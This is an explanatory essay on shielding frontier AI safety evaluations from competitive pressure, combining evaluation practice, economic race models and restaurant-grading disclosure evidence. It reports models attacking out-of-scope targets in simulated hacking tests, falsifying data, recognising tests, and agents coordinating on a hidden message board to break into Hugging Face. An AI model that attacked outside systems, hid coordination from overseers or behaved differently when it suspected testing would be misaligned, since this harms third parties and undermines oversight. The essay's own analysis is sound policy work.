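# Insulating the Safety Evaluation of Frontier AI Models from Commercial Competition

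## What is tested, who tests it, and what insulation would mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train and sell such models. Before releasing a new model, developers run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. They use the results to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or fix it first. Developers also compete to bring models to market first, and they mostly decide for themselves how this testing is done. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all face stricter outside scrutiny than AI systems do. Insulation means any arrangement that keeps a developer's competitive position from affecting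 the tests.

### Kinds of evaluation

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm, or could do on its own. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' skill in biology, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations in June 2026. The model scored 68% on World-Class Bio, a set of difficult questions about niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That was about nine points above its predecessor. Other tests were practical tasks, such as designing genetic sequences that evade the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. For this task SecureBio also used a "railfree" version of the model, which had neither filters nor trained refusals, to learn what the model could do whether or not the released product would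 agree to do it. The version with safeguards refused the task, while the railfree version evaded one commercial screening algorithm on most attempts, using an already known method that a criminal would find inconvenient.

Behaviour evaluations test whether a model does things nobody asked it to do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in hacking exercises where every system was simulated and an internet connection seemed to have been left on by mistake, to see whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

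Safeguard evaluations test how well a developer's protections prevent misuse. These protections may include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate filters that block them. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol after its limited release with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk biology prompts. The model answered 99% of the harmless prompts and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. Readers need both capability and safeguard scores to judge risk, because capability scores indicate how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, and safeguard scores indicate how likely that failure is.

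Evaluations of company practice examine the organisation rather than the model. An auditor might read internal records and interview staff to find out whether the safety team approved a release freely or signed off early to meet a deadline. Brundage and colleagues think this work is necessary because a model can do harm inside the company that built it, before any customer has seen it, and because thieves can steal even a well-behaved model. They use "audit" only for an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, with access to non-public information. Most of the outside testing described so far is narrower.

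### Who does the testing

Developers' own staff do the core safety testing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes a process in which internal teams first measure whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and then judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In-house testing can produce results the developer does not welcome. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its own safety policy. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI later said it based this judgement on automated benchmarks, some public and some private, and the opinion of specialists.

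Paid contractors supply testing as a service. One is Irregular, which has worked with Anthropic on cybersecurity evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "supplementation" when outside specialists extend a developer's own capacity and design tests for its internal use. Such work can be excellent, but it isn't a check on the developer, even though the people doing it have a different employer.

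Non-profits are the third group. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best known and focuses on whether models can carry out long tasks without supervision, while SecureBio covers biology. Government institutes are the fourth group. UK AISI lists misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems as its priorities. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of such institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya.

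The groups overlap. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money for other tests. It belongs to a consortium that SecureBio says won a European Commission tender to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. An evaluator's non-profit status therefore doesn't show who paid for a given test.

### An outside test, step by step

The developer first tells an evaluator that a model is coming. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The two sides then agree on terms, usually in a contract that outsiders never see. No binding standard governs these contracts, but several evaluators have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a list of minimum working conditions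 from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the outputs, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may let the evaluator train the model further on data the evaluator chooses. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the internals. The evaluator also needs to know what the training data covered, which tools the finished product will have, and what the developer's own tests found. Deeper access lets an evaluator find more problems, but it also gives a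 careless or dishonest evaluator more to leak.

The evaluator then runs its existing question sets, gives the model tools and tries different prompts to draw out its best performance, and has human experts probe it by hand. Developers often help with this, and that is not improper. For example, OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol, but SecureBio chose the methods. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones in three weeks or less, and many evaluators get less time than that. The developer may also still be changing the model during testing, so the version tested may differ from the version sold.

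The evaluator writes up its findings and shows the developer a draft. Under SecureBio's rules, the developer may ask for confidential business information to be removed, but may not have a result removed because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds details that would help someone build a weapon, and it tells readers if any omissions affect the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the developer a formal chance to correct factual errors. These are sensible rules, but they come from one evaluator and one group's proposals, and other contracts may give evaluators less freedom.

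The developer may summarise the evaluator's findings in its system card, the report it issues with a new model, or the evaluator may publish them separately. SecureBio publishes separately where disclosure is appropriate, to keep its findings from appearing out of context. In either case, the developer decides whether to release the model.

### How outside testing became a public question

In the summer of 2022 Beth Barnes left OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral organisation should be developing such tests. She founded ARC Evals, which became METR in December 2023. According to a March 2024 profile in TIME, the group first asked whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to make copies of itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with the group. Governments took up the idea within a year or so. Fifteen companies gave the Biden administration voluntary commitments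 that included testing for self-replication, and in November 2023, at a summit in Britain, 29 countries signed a declaration that developers of the most powerful systems are responsible for testing them. METR's own policy director, however, told TIME that "the evals are not ready."

For the next two years, mostly specialists discussed the subject. That changed in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) coordinated on a hidden message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached outside organisations' live systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left test machines connected to the internet. The people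 affected had no part in the testing or say in how it was done.

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document voluntarily promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic had already announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. NPR noted that no law yet required outside evaluation.

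### What insulation would cover

Insulation is easier to define than independence. A test involves five decisions, and for each, one can ask whether a developer that is in a hurry or behind its rivals could influence it.

- Whether to test at all. A developer that skips an outside test saves time and avoids an awkward result.
- Who tests. A developer with several evaluators to choose from can pick the one it expects to be lenient, a practice known as evaluator shopping.
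- For how long. Each extra week of testing before release is a week in which a competitor may release first.
- With what access. Keeping an evaluator at the black-box level protects trade secrets, and it also makes unpleasant discoveries less likely.
- What is published. A developer can leave a finding out of its system card, or describe it in softer terms than the evaluator would.

A developer may have a good reason for any of these choices. Restricting access lowers the risk of theft, and a minor update to an old model may not need a month of study. But the good reason and the commercial one often lead to the same choice, and an outsider can't tell which one drove the decision. Insulation would give the decision, or at least a veto over it, to someone who gains nothing from a fast release. It can also cover some parts of an evaluation and not others. SecureBio's rules partly insulate its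 methods and its right to publish, but they can't make a developer invite it to test a model or give it another week.

People who call for independent testing may have any of three proposals in mind, and the three are often confused.

One form of insulation is to protect the evaluator from the developer's competitive pressures. An evaluator that depends on a developer for income or for access to the next model has a reason to please it. The remedies concern money and contracts. SecureBio accepts no funding that depends on its results, and Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a developer.

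Another is to protect the testing schedule by requiring a minimum testing period before release, such as the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. This protection is separate from the evaluator's independence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, which would have been just as short for an evaluator with no ties to OpenAI. A developer could also allow two months of testing by a firm it had picked for its leniency.

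The last proposal is to end competition among evaluators, rather than among developers, by having one body test every developer's models so that no evaluator can win business by being lenient. Brundage and colleagues see no need for a single tester. They want evaluators free of commercial influence, but they also want a growing private market of them, with standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. A single tester could still depend on fees from the companies it examines and still get the model a week before launch. Evidence that short testing periods spoil results therefore doesn't support a monopoly. Nor can we work out how many weeks a test should take from evidence that auditors flatter the clients who pay them.

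### The limits of the science

Even a fully independent evaluator can run a poor test. A model that fails a task with one evaluator's prompts and tools might do better with a more skilful tester. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the lack of technical standards makes results from different evaluators hard to compare. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about settings other than the one tested. But he also thinks testing has produced fairly strong evidence that current systems do not misbehave in pursuit of long-term goals. Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots, and government institutes were still discussing open questions about them when they met in Seoul in 2026 (UK AISI, 2026).

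The most awkward problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Apollo concluded that, with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra attacked outside targets in UK AISI's testing, possibly because it had worked out that they were fake. UK AISI could not say how far this explained the attacks and has begun follow-up experiments to find out.

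## The economic case for taking safety testing out of the race

Better test methods help only if developers have a reason to use them. In most industries the market gives them one, because buyers pay less for a product they think is dangerous, accidents damage the maker's reputation, and injured customers sue. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, asked whether this standard account holds for AI. They concluded that AI companies have the same incentives as other companies, but weaker ones, and that competition could weaken them further.

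The case for insulation rests on four market failures: accidents can harm people who are not customers, buyers cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, a good test method benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and the developer that releases first wins a prize. The first two would lead even a monopolist to test too little, while the other two matter only where there are rivals. Most of the economic models focus on the prize for releasing first.

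### Why the market may pay for too little testing

Economists call harm to outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, an externality, and a company that does not pay for it has no financial reason to prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-made intimate images, which harm the people shown in them. It adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Courts can make the developer pay for some of the harm. But a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, as Askell and colleagues point out, and future generations cannot sue.

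Buyers are poorly placed to reward safety because they cannot inspect a model, just as they cannot inspect aviation software. They also learn little from using it, since serious accidents are rare. Suppose that tested models cause an accident 2% of the time and untested models 10%. If a buyer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have been tested or not, seeing it run without an accident should raise the buyer's estimate that it was tested from 50% to only 52%. If the model helps a stranger commit a crime, the buyer may never hear of it. Developers may not know much more about their models' safety, and an overconfident developer will test too little even when acting in good faith.

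Designing a safety test can require rare expertise in fields such as virology, skill at drawing out a model's abilities, and sometimes classified information, according to *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues. Many of the resulting tests work on any developer's model. Suppose a new test costs 10 to design and is worth 4 to each of five developers. It is worth 20 to the industry, but no developer will pay 10 for a benefit of 4, and each would rather wait for another to publish. This makes test methods a public good, which is an argument for funding them jointly or from taxes. UK AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations.

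The argument has limits. Some methods need so much tuning to one model that rivals gain little from them. A developer can also keep rivals from benefiting by keeping a method secret, although outsiders then can't check the results. Governments could also fund testing without doing it themselves. Thurnherr and colleagues want a competitive market of organisations that design evaluations, partly because a government institute could lose its budget and leave nobody else able to do the work.

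Writers on AI competition disagree about how much a developer gains from being first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list several advantages. Early users generate data that improve the model, customers who have built their work around one model find it costly to switch, and a developer with a better model in-house can use it to build the next one faster. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, think the gain is much smaller. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, that rivals soon copy or reverse-engineer the leader's work, and that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover keep its market. Askell and colleagues leave the question open. They note that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes, and they present their own analysis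 as a study of the more pessimistic case. Even without a finish line, developers can still gain from speed if the leaders are close together and each wants to stay in front.

### The "precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of such a race, which economists were still citing and criticising in 2026. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a ceiling μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score in the race is c − s, so extra safety slows it by the same amount, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of how careful the losers were.

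A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The ceiling on skill, μ, measures how much skill counts. When μ is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, at a cost of ε/n. It stops cutting when gain and cost are equal, which gives:

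s = μ/(en), and a probability of disaster of 1 − μ/(en)

If μ is en or more, every team chooses complete safety.

Suppose instead that each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. It then chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), and the probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)). If everyone's capability is public, only the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up counts. The runner-up can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, and the leader can afford to be just safe enough that this isn't worth the risk. That level is s = Δ/e, and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). For higher values of μ some winners reach complete safety and the formulas change. With μ at 1, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

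| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, at enmity 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take big risks and the winner among more teams is seldom weak. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that a market split among more firms is more dangerous, because the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people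 can, even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams in their model are safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. That would complicate safety evaluation, since every rival can learn from a published capability score how far ahead or behind it is.

The teams in the model gamble even though a disaster is as bad for them as anything that can happen to them, so the model does not depend on harm to outsiders. It does depend on the assumption that every bit of safety slows a team down. A developer that could finish its tests overnight would not have to choose between safety and speed. The model also has no customers or evaluators, and it covers only one race.

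### Two labs and one test

A simpler example brings back the outsiders. Two labs compete for a prize of 100, which they share if they release together. If only one skips its safety test, it releases first and takes the whole prize. An untested model has a 10% chance of an accident and a tested one 2%. An accident costs the lab responsible 50 and outsiders 1,000. Each lab can expect to earn:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
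|---|---|---|
| Lab tests | 50 − 1 = 49 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Lab skips | 100 − 5 = 95 | 50 − 5 = 45 |

The lab that tests alone has a negative payoff because it releases its model too late to earn anything but still runs the 2% risk.

Skipping safety testing earns a lab 46 more whatever its rival does, so both labs skip it and earn 45 each, when both could have earned 49 by testing. In this prisoner's dilemma, the expected harm to outsiders is 200 (two models, each with a 10% chance of doing 1,000 of damage), compared with 40 if both labs had tested. By failing to agree, the labs together lose 8 and outsiders lose an expected 160, so most of the benefit of fixing the problem would go to people who have no say in the labs' decisions.

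A court could change the lab's choice by making it pay for more of the damage. Testing cuts the chance of an accident by eight percentage points and costs the lab 50 in lost prize money, so testing is the better choice when an accident would cost the lab more than 625 (50 ÷ 0.08). This threshold is the same whether or not the rival tests. A lab that had to pay for all the damage would test, because an accident would cost it 1,050: its own loss of 50 plus the outsiders' 1,000.

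But liability gives a lab a reason to test only if the lab can pay the damages. A lab worth 300 can't lose more than 300, so testing saves it at most 24 and still costs it 50. It will skip testing even if the damages rise from 1,000 to a million. Askell and colleagues note in a footnote that a company whose losses stop at its ability to pay will give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Liability can even favour the lab that can't pay for its accidents. If its rival is rich enough to pay the full 1,050, the rival will test, come second and expect to lose 21. The rival would do better not to release at all, which leaves the market to the poorer lab. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a related pressure on AI start-ups, whose owners and managers probably worry about survival as well as market leadership, and proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks.

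Full liability may also be too much. For a single developer, Choi and colleagues find that the right liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the harm to society and C is the consumer benefit per unit of the developer's profit. If consumers gain twice the developer's profit, the developer should pay for a third of the harm. A developer that paid for all the harm but kept only a third of the benefit would be too slow to release useful models.

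### When rivals can hold each other to it

Askell and colleagues ask when a company would cooperate, meaning that it develops responsibly in the expectation that others will too. Let p be its estimate of the chance that its rival cooperates. The company should cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is what it gets if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Five things therefore help: more trust, a larger gain from joint restraint, a smaller loss for the company that restrains itself alone, a smaller gain for the one that cheats, and a worse outcome when everyone cheats.

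With the two labs' numbers, the left side is 50p − 1 and the right side is 50p + 45, so the right side is larger for every value of p. Each lab would skip testing even if it were certain that the other would test. In a situation like this, appeals for trust among developers won't work unless somebody also changes the payoffs.

Repetition helps, because developers compete again with each new model. Suppose two labs agree to test their models, and that if either lab skips testing once, both skip it from then on. A lab that cheats gains 46 now and loses 4 in every later round, so keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if the lab values each round at least 92% as much as the one before. A lab that expects the next model to determine who leads the industry won't be that patient. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would make the repeated game closer to a one-off game.

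At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In its model, two firms advance a technology, and the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises as the technology advances. A firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each sees at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If each is slow to learn this, the firms may never stop, and disaster becomes certain. Faster detection does not always help, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

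*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research catches up. Firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced models for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

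This contradicts what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. In their model, teams choose once and can't react to each other, so learning that a rival is close only makes them take more risk. Firms that can react may use the same knowledge to check that a rival is keeping its side of a bargain, and outside evaluators of unreleased AI systems could help with that checking. The later models seem closer to AI developers' situation, since developers watch each other from release to release. But the firms in those models hold back because a disaster would ruin them too, and they would not have that reason if an accident hurt only outsiders.

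Even the risk of a catastrophe that would harm every firm may not be enough to make firms slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe strikes everyone, whoever causes it, so the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether a firm waits. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh seems to depend on whether a firm that slows down can expect its rival to slow down too. If it can't, slowing down only lets the rival win.

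A little experimental evidence adds to the mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate pay, but increased the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all led to unsafe choices, which appetite for risk alone did not explain. These results may not apply to AI companies, because the players were volunteers rather than board members and bore the risk themselves.

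### Tests and audits inside the models

Most race models treat safety as a quantity that a firm buys. Choi and colleagues instead model the testing itself, with two developers who can each release now or spend a period testing. A test detects an unsafe model with some probability, so passing doesn't prove that a model is safe. Release reveals whether it is, and a developer can withdraw an unsafe model, but only after it has done harm. A developer that releases a safe model first keeps more than half the market.

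Suppose a safety test is perfect and releasing a model without testing it loses money on average. Two competing developers would earn the most in total if both waited to test. Competition can still make both release immediately, because each wants the larger market share. The incentive to rush is stronger when their models use similar technology, because if one is safe the other probably is too, which gives each developer more to gain by releasing first. In some cases, a developer rushes only because it expects its rival to. Improving the tests does not steadily reduce the problem.

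In the same economic model, competition can also delay release too long. If testing is poor and the technologies are alike, each developer may wait for the other's release to show whether such AI models are safe. Too few then release early, even though early release by both would earn more. A rule that makes every developer wait can therefore be a mistake.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to the September 2026 White House accord on outside audits, which does not limit the speed of development. In the model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to a common pace chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

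The gap arises because a racing lab requires a larger reduction in danger before it will accept delay. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it bears only a third of the danger it creates and a month's delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize.

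Gan treats the accord's audits as a way to raise safety effort. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The chance would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising the share they devote to research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. These percentages are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from another group's worked example and chose other inputs so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The mechanism, in which a lab that feels safer can go faster, is more believable than the numbers. A minimum testing period before release would not stop this either, because a developer can train its next model while evaluators examine the current one.

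*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies along a chain of development that each invest in performance and safety. In this model, a low legal minimum for safety can make the product less safe than having no minimum, but a well-chosen one can leave both companies better off because each knows the other must comply. In the two-lab example, a rule that forces both labs to test is worth 4 to each, so both should be willing to sign it.

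### What the result depends on

The two-lab example assumes that testing takes time and that this time is worth a great deal. Suppose instead that the first lab to release gets only part of the prize and the other gets the rest. A lab that skips testing while the other tests then gets the first lab's part minus 5, compared with 49 if both test. Testing becomes the better choice once the first lab's part falls below 54. So if the Lawfare article is right that a lead in AI does not last, the dilemma could disappear, but only if the lead is worth very little. A 60 to 40 split is enough to make both labs skip. If an accident costs the lab 300 instead of 50, the limit rises to 74, so modest liability and a modest first-mover advantage can together make testing the better choice when neither would alone.

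*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the payoffs in another way. Racing is the best choice regardless of what the opponent does only if the gains from winning are as large as its supporters believe. The paper argues that they may overestimate those gains and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. A company that believed this would assess the payoffs differently and might find it better to slow down. But companies act on their own beliefs, and those that spend heavily on speed presumably believe the gains are large.

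The example also assumes that nobody pays extra for a tested model. If buyers could see which model had passed a serious test and enough of them waited for it, a lab that skipped testing would lose most of the market. Both labs would then test without any rule, which would also make outsiders safer, at least from the accidents that buyers care about too. Disclosure and reputation are meant to work this way, but somebody has to find out the facts first. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025), users rely on media to tell them which developers are careful. Some outlets investigate, while others don't because they want to avoid the cost. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites a similar earlier result, in which safe development required users to base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators were.

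If safety does sell, a developer profits from passing a test whether or not the test was strict. Buyers who cannot judge a model probably cannot judge its evaluator either, so the developer has a commercial reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

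## The economic case for leaving safety testing open to competition

Competition can also push companies to reveal what they know, protect their reputations and look for faults that an official inspector would miss. Economists have worked out the conditions under which it does so. Frontier AI meets them only in part, but well enough in places that badly designed insulation from competition could do harm.

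### Why silence can count against a developer

Buyers who cannot test a model can still draw conclusions from what its developer chooses to disclose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed this idea into a theory of voluntary disclosure. In Milgrom's paper, buyers assume that any information a seller withholds is unfavorable, so a seller with good news has a strong incentive to share it.

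Suppose that models score between 0 and 100 for safety, with every score equally likely, and that buyers will pay 1 for each point. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. If all developers stay silent, buyers expect the average score and pay 50 for any model. A developer with a score of 80 would lose 30 by staying silent, so it publishes, as does every other developer above 50. Buyers then infer that silent developers scored below 50 and pay them only 25. Developers between 25 and 50 now publish too, which lowers the price of the remaining models to 12.5, and the process continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. Where it works, a government has to punish lying but doesn't need to require publication.

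Fewer developers disclose their scores if proof is expensive. When proving a score costs 20, a developer with a score below 40 is better off staying silent and being treated as a 20, the average for the silent group. When proof costs 50, nobody publishes. For a frontier model, the evaluator's fee may be a small part of this cost compared with the delay and the risk to trade secrets.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling also breaks down when buyers can't be sure the seller knows how good its product is. If half of all developers have never run the test, and buyers cannot tell which half, a model with no published result sells for about 41. Any developer with a worse result than that can withhold it and pass for one that never ran the test. AI developers can do this easily, because the tests are immature and "we don't know yet" is often true.

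Buyers must also be able to compare the results. For some time, OpenAI reported its models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, using 477 of the 500 tasks. Anthropic used all 500 and changed the number of attempts it averaged from one release to the next. Both companies published their scores, but a buyer could not have compared them directly.

Better tests and common formats could ease all of these problems, but they would not help where buyers don't care about the result. A company that wants help with its software will pay more for a model that never deletes its files, but it has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger design a pathogen.

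Even when sellers have a simple official grade to show, they don't always behave as the theory predicts. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of restaurants that could choose whether to display their hygiene grades, found that some of the best did not display them. The study explains this as countersignalling, in which the better A-grade restaurants showed their confidence by displaying nothing, while weaker As and stronger Bs displayed their grades to stand out from the rest.

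### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence on disclosure comes from restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put hygiene grades in restaurant windows. From January 1998 its inspectors left a card after each visit showing an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, or the bare score for anything lower. The county had already inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the results. Some cities in the county took months to make posting compulsory, so researchers could compare compulsory with voluntary posting.

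*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) matched the inspection records of 13,544 restaurants with their sales tax records. Before restaurants displayed hygiene grade cards, their revenue did not respond to changes in their hygiene. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. After allowing for changes in the scoring rules, Jin and Leslie estimated that inspection scores rose by 4.4 points under compulsory display and 3.25 points under voluntary display. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

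Restaurants improved nearly as much where displaying grade cards was voluntary as where it was compulsory. This may reflect unravelling, but Jin and Leslie warned that owners may instead have expected compulsory display to reach them soon. The revenue figures also count against unravelling, because under voluntary display restaurants with Bs and Cs did not do measurably worse than those with As. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers assumed a restaurant without a card had not yet been inspected. The same confusion lets an AI developer hide a bad result among rivals that have no results.

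Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the fall in hospital admissions. They extended Jin and Leslie's hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must file by law. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the grades were introduced. The main cause was contaminated eggs, apparently from a single large ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and cases fell across the region.

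Los Angeles was therefore recovering from an outbreak that northern California never had. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the rate of salmonella illness fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's statistical model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades, and it produced the same "effect" there. The model also assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and used Southern California as the comparison, the effect of the grades disappeared.

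Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, accepted that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, though it remained pronounced relative to central and northern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and inspectors needed months to visit the roughly 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, yet the whole region improved at once and by the same amount. The decline had also begun in 1994. On this evidence, Handan-Nader and Ho make the stronger argument.

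Nobody in this dispute overturned the findings on revenue and inspection scores, which Ho and colleagues did not re-examine. The case therefore still supports the claim that customers respond to a simple grade and that businesses work to get a better one, but it is no longer good evidence that this made anyone safer. An AI developer might likewise raise its published safety score and win customers without reducing the chance of a serious accident, and it could take years for anyone to notice. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 study, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified, but nobody checked the finding for nearly 15 years.

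How a regulator presents a result also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review site Yelp, found that posting San Francisco's hygiene scores online cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, and that a plain warning message cut it by a further 9%. A system card that runs to hundreds of pages is much harder to take in than a plain warning.

### Reputation and the "race to the top"

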